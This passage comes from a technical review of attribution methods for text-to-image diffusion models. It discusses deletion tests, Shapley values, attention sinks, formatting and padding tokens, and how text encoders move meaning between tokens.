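The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the entire difference in output between the prompt and the baseline. Yadeta's master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5, together with the closely related Aumann–Shapley values and with cross-attention maps. Its method, DiffuSAGE, scores prompt tokens and denoising steps.

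Yadeta tested DiffuSAGE by inserting and deleting inputs in order of their scores. If the ranking is good, the output recovers quickly during insertion and deteriorates quickly during deletion. DiffuSAGE improved the insertion result by 12.4% and the deletion result by 9.1% compared with two earlier methods, DF-RISE and DF-CAM. These results support its ranking of inputs but are weaker evidence for its heat maps, which rely partly on cross-attention to link tokens to regions and so share the problems of cross-attention.

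Tang and colleagues' second objection is a less convincing reason to prefer attention. If a small change to the prompt alters the whole picture, a faithful account of influence has to include that. In practice, it is hard to distinguish a word's specific effect from the disturbance that any edit would cause, but solving that problem requires a control rather than a different kind of map.

Comparing single noise predictions instead of generated pictures avoids the disturbance. *Watch Your Steps* (2023) does this for InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. The method adds a fixed amount of noise to a picture, predicts that noise once with the instruction and once with an empty instruction, and takes the absolute difference at each location. The result is close to an information map at a single noise level, except that it covers the whole instruction instead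 of one word. *Early Timestep Zero-Shot Candidate Selection for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) uses such maps to choose among several edits of one picture, preferring those that leave irrelevant areas unchanged. This task requires only a rough estimate of where the edit belongs. As an attribution map, the method is fragile because the best noise level varies from picture to picture, as Kong and colleagues found.

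All the deletion tests so far have trouble with redundant words. If "hospital" or "bed" alone is enough to produce a bed, both words score zero. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. "Bed" gets credit for the bed only when it is added before "hospital", which happens in half of the orders. The same is true of "hospital", so each word scores ½ and the scores add up to the whole effect.

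The number of subsets doubles with each added word, so a ten-word prompt has 1,024. At 60 denoiser runs per picture, calculating exact Shapley values takes 61,440 runs for a single seed. Many of the subsets, such as "a in", are also unlike anything in the training captions. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for text-to-image models, but for the people who contributed training data, such as artists, rather than for the words of a prompt. It too notes that each query to a model like FLUX takes a lot of computation.

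Other recent methods change the prompt and treat the model as a black box. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) makes many small variations of an editing instruction, applies each to the same input picture and compares the results. Because the method needs no access to the network, it can explain models whose attention weights are unavailable. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, add, remove or replace one concept at a time and use a second model to judge whether the picture still matches the prompt. They tested this on Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image.

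GPT-Image matched its prompts less well when words for relations and actions were removed. Imagen 4 had more trouble with added settings that conflicted with the scene. The method describes such patterns in sentences instead of drawing a map. It also keeps the prompt grammatical, so replacing "man" with "woman" in "a man and his son" also changes "his" to "her". This makes the prompt more natural, but a test of one token's map would have to account for the second changed word. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model followed its prompt, so a word could alter half the picture without affecting the score.

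### A sound deletion test

A good test of a word's map starts by generating the picture with and without the word, using the same starting noise and the same values for any noise the sampler adds along the way. The test also needs a neutral edit as a control, such as a paraphrase that people agree keeps the meaning. Several paraphrases are better than one, because a paraphrase can also change the picture substantially. The test then measures how much more the picture changes when the word is removed than when the prompt is only reworded.

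Before deleting anything, the experimenter marks the bright region of the map, using a threshold chosen on other pictures. The change inside this region and the change in the rest of the picture should then be separate results. Suppose the neutral edits change the average pixel by 0.10 everywhere. Three outcomes for "hat" would mean different things:

| Change inside the bright region | Change elsewhere | Interpretation |
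|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | The word matters mainly where the map is bright |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | The word matters, but the map doesn't show where |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | The word makes almost no difference here |

A single correlation would not distinguish these outcomes. Pixel differences are also not enough, because a hat that moves can change as many pixels as one that disappears. The test needs a measure of content as well, such as a person or a detector checking whether the hat is still there.

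One seed isn't enough, because a particular starting noise may make a hat more or less likely. Kaplan and colleagues generated five pictures per prompt, which is a reasonable minimum. For a ten-word prompt with two neutral edits, five seeds require 65 pictures, or 3,900 denoiser runs, fewer than the roughly 5,500 needed to compute CMI maps of every word for the five original pictures.

The experimenter should also compare the map with simple alternatives, including the map of a different word and an outline of the object. If the outline of the hat predicts the change as well as the attention map for "hat" does, the map provides no information about influence beyond the hat's location. If a word seems to have no effect, the experimenter should also delete it together with any word that might imply it, as "hospital" implies "bed".

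## Heavily attended tokens and the tokens that carry the meaning

Deleting a word and regenerating the image shows whether the word mattered, but not how its meaning reached the image. DAAM maps rest on the assumption that the image gets the meaning of "hat" from the token "hat", at the locations that attend to it most. Researchers can test this by changing the network partway through a run. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the tokens with the most attention were often not words, and a word's meaning could reach the image through other tokens, including padding and formatting markers.

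### Changing the network in the middle of a run

At the earlier location, "cat", "hat" and the end token had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To block attention to "cat", an experimenter subtracts a very large number from its score before the softmax. Its weight falls to zero, and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Replacing the value vector of "cat" with zeros leaves all three weights the same, but the location receives nothing for the 0.67 it gives to "cat". Disabling a head removes its whole output, which draws on every token. Experimenters can also copy vectors from a run with another prompt to see whether that prompt's object appears in the image.

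Each test compares images generated from the same starting noise. LPIPS is a standard measure of the distance between two images in the features that a vision network extracts from them, and is 0 for identical images. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. A change to an image can raise LPIPS without lowering the CLIP score. For example, if a red bus turns to face the other way, the image still matches "a red bus" as well as before.

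### Blocking the most attended token in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa (ICML 2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3 on the 553 short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that covers objects, counts, colours and positions. At every denoising step, they blocked the token that received the most attention in each head. In layer 12 of 24, this token received about 9.5% of all attention on average, compared with 0.02% if attention were split evenly over the 4,429 tokens.

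| Tokens blocked per head | Layers | Change in CLIP score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 12 | −0.0005 | −0.0017 to +0.0007 |
| Top 1 | 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | −0.0001 to +0.0020 |
| Top 5 | 12 | +0.0011 | +0.0003 to +0.0020 |

Wu and Summa decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.002 as negligible. The lower end of each interval is the largest loss that fits the data, and none reaches −0.002. Blocking the top five tokens slightly raised the CLIP score and lowered the score from HPS-v2, a model that predicts human preferences, by 0.0020, or less than 1%.

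Blocking tokens in layer 12 did change the pictures. The average LPIPS was 0.19 with one token blocked and 0.31 with five. In a separate test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa blocked the same token in all heads of layer 12. LPIPS was 0.347 for the most attended token, more than six times the 0.053 for a random one.

So the heavily attended token did have an effect, but the sixfold difference may be due more to the kind of token than to the amount of attention. Nearly all the top tokens (47,999 of 48,000 records) were text tokens, while about 92% of the sequence is image patches, so a token picked at random from the whole sequence would usually be a patch. Blocking a random text token instead would separate the two explanations.

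An unchanged average CLIP score rules out widespread failure. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 0.33 for FLUX.1 pictures made from a full prompt and 0.10 for those made from padding alone. If one picture in a hundred lost the prompt completely, the average would therefore fall by 0.0023, which is more than the intervals allow.

CLIP scores could miss smaller errors because they barely reflect how objects relate to each other, as OpenCLIP's near-chance results on the ARO relations showed. Moving a cat from the left of a dog to its right would hardly affect the score. Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not the object detector that normally checks GenEval's counts and positions. They also had another model answer questions about the pictures, and its results barely changed either (+0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to +0.0040).

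The intervention also blocked tokens in at most three of the 24 layers, so information from a blocked token could still reach the image through the other layers. The result shows that the image can match its prompt without that token in the blocked layers, which is weaker than showing that the token contributes nothing to the match.

### Formatting tokens in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image's text encoder is a language model that takes input formatted as a conversation, so the system wraps every prompt in a chat template. After encoding, it discards the opening instructions but keeps five tokens that follow the prompt, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Li and colleagues found that these formatting tokens, which are the same for every prompt, receive far more attention than the prompt's own words.

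| Prompts | Content tokens (average) | Formatting tokens' share of image-to-text attention | Attention per formatting token, relative to a content token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 553 short prompts | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| 1,065 long prompts | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |
| 1,000 Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |

The formatting tokens no longer receive most of the attention in long prompts because it is spread over many more words, but each formatting token still receives about seven times as much as a content token.

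The formatting tokens enter the denoiser with very little information about the object, even though they come after the prompt and the encoder could have moved its meaning into them. When Li and colleagues combined the content tokens of one prompt with the formatting tokens of another, the picture still showed the first prompt's object. They also averaged the formatting tokens of 100 prompts and used this average in 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the normal picture was 0.99, where 1 means identical features. In a few cases the object disappeared and the model drew a portrait of a person, as it does for an empty prompt. Stronger guidance mostly brought the object back.

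The formatting tokens seem to acquire the prompt's meaning from the image. Li and colleagues generated an apple while stopping the formatting tokens from attending to the prompt's words, first in the first block and then in progressively more of the later ones, and the apple still appeared. Stopping the formatting tokens from attending to the image made little difference in the first block alone, but doing so in the first two blocks removed the apple. Li and colleagues infer that the meaning passes from the prompt's words to the image in the first block, then from the image to the formatting tokens in the second, and that later blocks get it from the formatting tokens.

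The evidence is weakest for the last step of this route. In the earlier experiment that turned an apple into a banana, Li and colleagues copied the vectors of the image tokens along with those of the text, so the banana may have come from either. When they copied only the formatting tokens' vectors, the apple broke down after a fraction of the blocks, but no banana appeared. When they copied only the vectors of the prompt's words, the apple barely changed until they had replaced nearly all the blocks, and again no banana appeared. The formatting tokens seem to be needed to keep the apple, but they are not enough to specify a banana. Li and colleagues accept that the image tokens also hold part of the object's identity.

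Those experiments used a single denoising step, but the pruning test used full runs. Li and colleagues disabled 288 of the 1,440 heads during the last 80% of the steps and scored the pictures on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects are present:

| Heads disabled | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| The 288 that attend most to the prompt's words | 75.5 |
| The 288 that attend most to the formatting tokens | 69.6 |
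| 288 at random | 51.3 |

Disabling 360 of the heads that attend most to the words still gave a score of 74.7 for getting the objects right, so these heads have little effect on the objects late in the run. Disabling them did change how the picture looks, with LPIPS reaching 0.39 and a predicted human preference score falling from 9.56 to 8.76. Li and colleagues left the first 20% of the steps untouched because the object's identity is decided then, so the test can't show whether the same heads matter during those steps.

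Random pruning does the most damage, probably because it also removes heads that link image patches to one another. Disabling even a small fraction of these heads breaks the image into incoherent pieces.

### Dispensable in one model, needed in another

Blocking the most attended tokens did not hurt the match in Stable Diffusion 3, while tampering with them destroyed the apple in Qwen-Image. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

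| | Wu and Summa | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 3 | Qwen-Image |
| Text encoder | CLIP and T5 | Language model with a chat format |
| Most attended tokens | Text tokens of unknown kind | Formatting tokens |
| Intervention | One to five tokens per head, in up to 3 of 24 layers | All five formatting tokens, in successive blocks |
| Denoising steps | All 20 | One |
| Outcome | Average CLIP score | Whether the apple is still there |

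The outcome measure explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. A CLIP score doesn't register a change from one apple to another, but it would drop if apples regularly disappeared. The intervention seems more important. If five tokens hold similar information, blocking one in a single layer removes little, whereas changing all five in successive layers leaves no token to replace them. The encoders matter too, because Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat format and so lacks the kind of tokens Li and colleagues studied.

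Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several interventions on the same models, which removes some of these differences. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, they picked the 50 heads whose attention was most concentrated on a single token and measured the average change over four scores, two for matching the prompt and two for predicted preference or quality.

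| Intervention in the 50 heads | FLUX.1 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress attention to the most attended tokens | −0.19% | −0.36% |
| Set those tokens' value vectors to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% |
| Disable the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% |

Both earlier results therefore have a counterpart within one model. Suppressing attention to a sink does very little harm, as in Stable Diffusion 3, and disabling the heads around it does more. The larger loss isn't all due to sinks, though. In Z-Image, disabling 50 random heads lowered the scores by 1.84%, so most of the 2.36% drop would be expected from losing any 50 heads.

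A sink can also be essential. Infinity-2B generates images from coarse to fine instead of by denoising. When Li, Yang and colleagues removed its heavily attended first token from the start, GenEval accuracy fell from 64.6 to 11.4. That token represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, so the drop may come more from losing its contents than from losing a sink.

Heavily used tokens can even play different roles within one network. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) studied registers, which are extra tokens that stand for neither text nor image patches. When they tested how well each register predicts the image's class, some reached an accuracy of about 0.9, while those with the longest vectors reached only about 0.02. The informative registers attended to recognisable regions, such as a bird or a branch. The amount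 of attention alone therefore doesn't show whether a token is absorbing surplus attention or storing something the network needs.

Settling this question for Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image would require blocking all non-word tokens in every layer after the second, throughout a full run, and checking the objects with a detector.

### Meaning that moves inside the text encoder

The text encoder moves information between tokens before the denoiser receives the text vectors. In U-Net models, this is the only stage where that can happen, because the vectors stay fixed afterwards.

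Padding tokens fill a short prompt up to a standard length. Toker and colleagues encoded 500 prompts, replaced every word's vector with one from an empty prompt, and generated pictures from what remained in the padding. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, these pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompt. The developers of these models kept the text encoder fixed while training the denoiser. In LDM and a U-Net combined with the language model LLaMA, training also adjusted the encoder, and the padding carried meaning. With the LLaMA model, pictures generated from the padding alone were closer to the normal ones than pictures generated from the words alone (KID, a measure of distance between sets of images, was 0.48 for the padding and 7.37 for the words). Maps for the prompt's words would therefore miss most of what conditions that model.

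In transformers with joint attention, padding can also pick up information during denoising. Toker and colleagues repeated the replacement before every attention block of FLUX.1 at every denoising step. Pictures generated from padding alone had a CLIP score of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.10 for an empty prompt and 0.33 for the full one. When they kept the words and replaced the padding, the score stayed at 0.33 but details of the picture changed. Blocking the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 had the same pattern of effects. Some of those sinks may be padding, but Wu and Summa left identifying them to later work.

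Meaning also moves between words, and how much depends on the encoder. Kaplan and colleagues generated pictures from single tokens. T5 splits "pelican" into three tokens, and only the middle one produces a pelican by itself. In the fast version of FLUX.1, which uses T5, 89% of the words and phrases had at least one token that could produce the object or property by itself. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that uses CLIP, only 45% did. Most of the meaning there had moved to the end token, which alone produced a picture matching the whole prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt.

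Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, had found the same tendency in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They swapped the end tokens of 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The pictures tended to follow the prompt that had supplied the end token, especially in the shape of the object. Yet more than 90% of the cross-attention went to the start token, which can't contain anything about the prompt because CLIP's encoder works from left to right. (The figure of 77% to 80% for the prompt's own tokens in SDXL comes from another model and may count the start token among them.)

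The end token's map does not make up for this either. *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control* (2025) reports that attention to the end token does not reliably indicate the main objects in a picture, while attention to the start token consistently marks the background.

The clearest evidence that the encoder determines which token matters comes from a comparison that changed little else. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small transformers with separate cross-attention layers to draw two shapes from prompts like "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some received T5's vectors. Others received a fixed random vector for each word plus its position, so no word's vector held information about its neighbours. Both kinds learned the task about equally well.

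With random vectors, one attention head used the relation word to mark where the first shape should go. Removing that head's attention to the relation word lowered layout accuracy from 67% to 33%. With T5, masking the relation word had little effect, but masking the second shape word cut the accuracy for shapes, colours and layout by 50%. T5 had put the relation into the vector for "circle". Wang, Fan and Pan confirmed this by changing only that vector. When they subtracted the component for "lower left" and added the one for "lower right", the shapes moved accordingly.

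This shortcut made the T5 models fragile. Inserting "the" before the second shape lowered their layout accuracy from 81% to 50%, but did not affect the models with random vectors. In PixArt-Sigma, a full-size model that uses T5, both the relation word and the object words carried spatial information. However, this was tested on only 8 of 30 object pairs, because the model handled spatial relations too poorly on the rest.

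### What a content word's map can miss

Suppose a DAAM-style map for "apple" in Qwen-Image adds up the image-to-text weights from all 60 blocks. If Li and colleagues are right, the word's meaning enters the image in the first block, which supplies only one sixtieth of the maps in the sum. Many of the other maps with high weights come from heads that could be disabled late in the run without losing the apple. The sum also leaves out attention to the formatting tokens, which help keep the apple in place, because it uses only the column for "apple".

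The finished map may still outline the apple well, since patches that already look like an apple match the key for that word. Adding the formatting tokens' maps wouldn't make it an accurate measure of influence. Those tokens gathered information from the image as a whole, so for "a red apple on a table" there is no way to divide their attention between "red", "apple" and "table".

Because of the encoder, a word can also affect the image in ways its map doesn't show, as when "table" turned "pool" into a pool table. Kaplan and colleagues found that FLUX.1 drew a pedestrian crossing instead of the animal when given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station". They got the animal back by encoding "standing zebra" separately.

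Other maps show attention that makes no difference. DAAM's threshold gives every token a region, including the tokens within "pelican" that don't produce the bird. When Kaplan and colleagues masked all such tokens, about 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still matched them.

Not all of this applies to the U-Nets on which Tang and colleagues built DAAM. In a U-Net, information cannot pass through the image and back to the text tokens, and Toker and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2 ignores its padding. Some of the evidence for U-Nets concerns the text encoder, covering the end token in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, and padding where training has adjusted the encoder. The only other evidence is a test by Wu and Summa, who blocked the most attended text token in the middle block of SDXL for 100 prompts. The CLIP score changed by −0.0003 (interval −0.0019 to +0.0012).

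The finding that formatting tokens pick up meaning during denoising concerns only transformers. Li and colleagues saw the same concentration of attention in FLUX.2 (92% of image-to-text attention) and Krea-2-Turbo (67%). Copying heads between runs also gave similar results in both models, but they report the blocking experiment only for Qwen-Image.

Deleting a word from the prompt avoids the problem because it removes the word's influence through every token at once, including the end token and the padding. Conditional mutual information avoids it for the same reason, but neither method shows which tokens carried the word's meaning.

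The interventions above all act on whole tokens or whole heads. An experimenter could test a map's shape more directly by blocking attention to "apple" only from the patches where its map is bright, and then only from an equal number of dark patches. If both changes affected the apple equally, the map would not show where the word acts.
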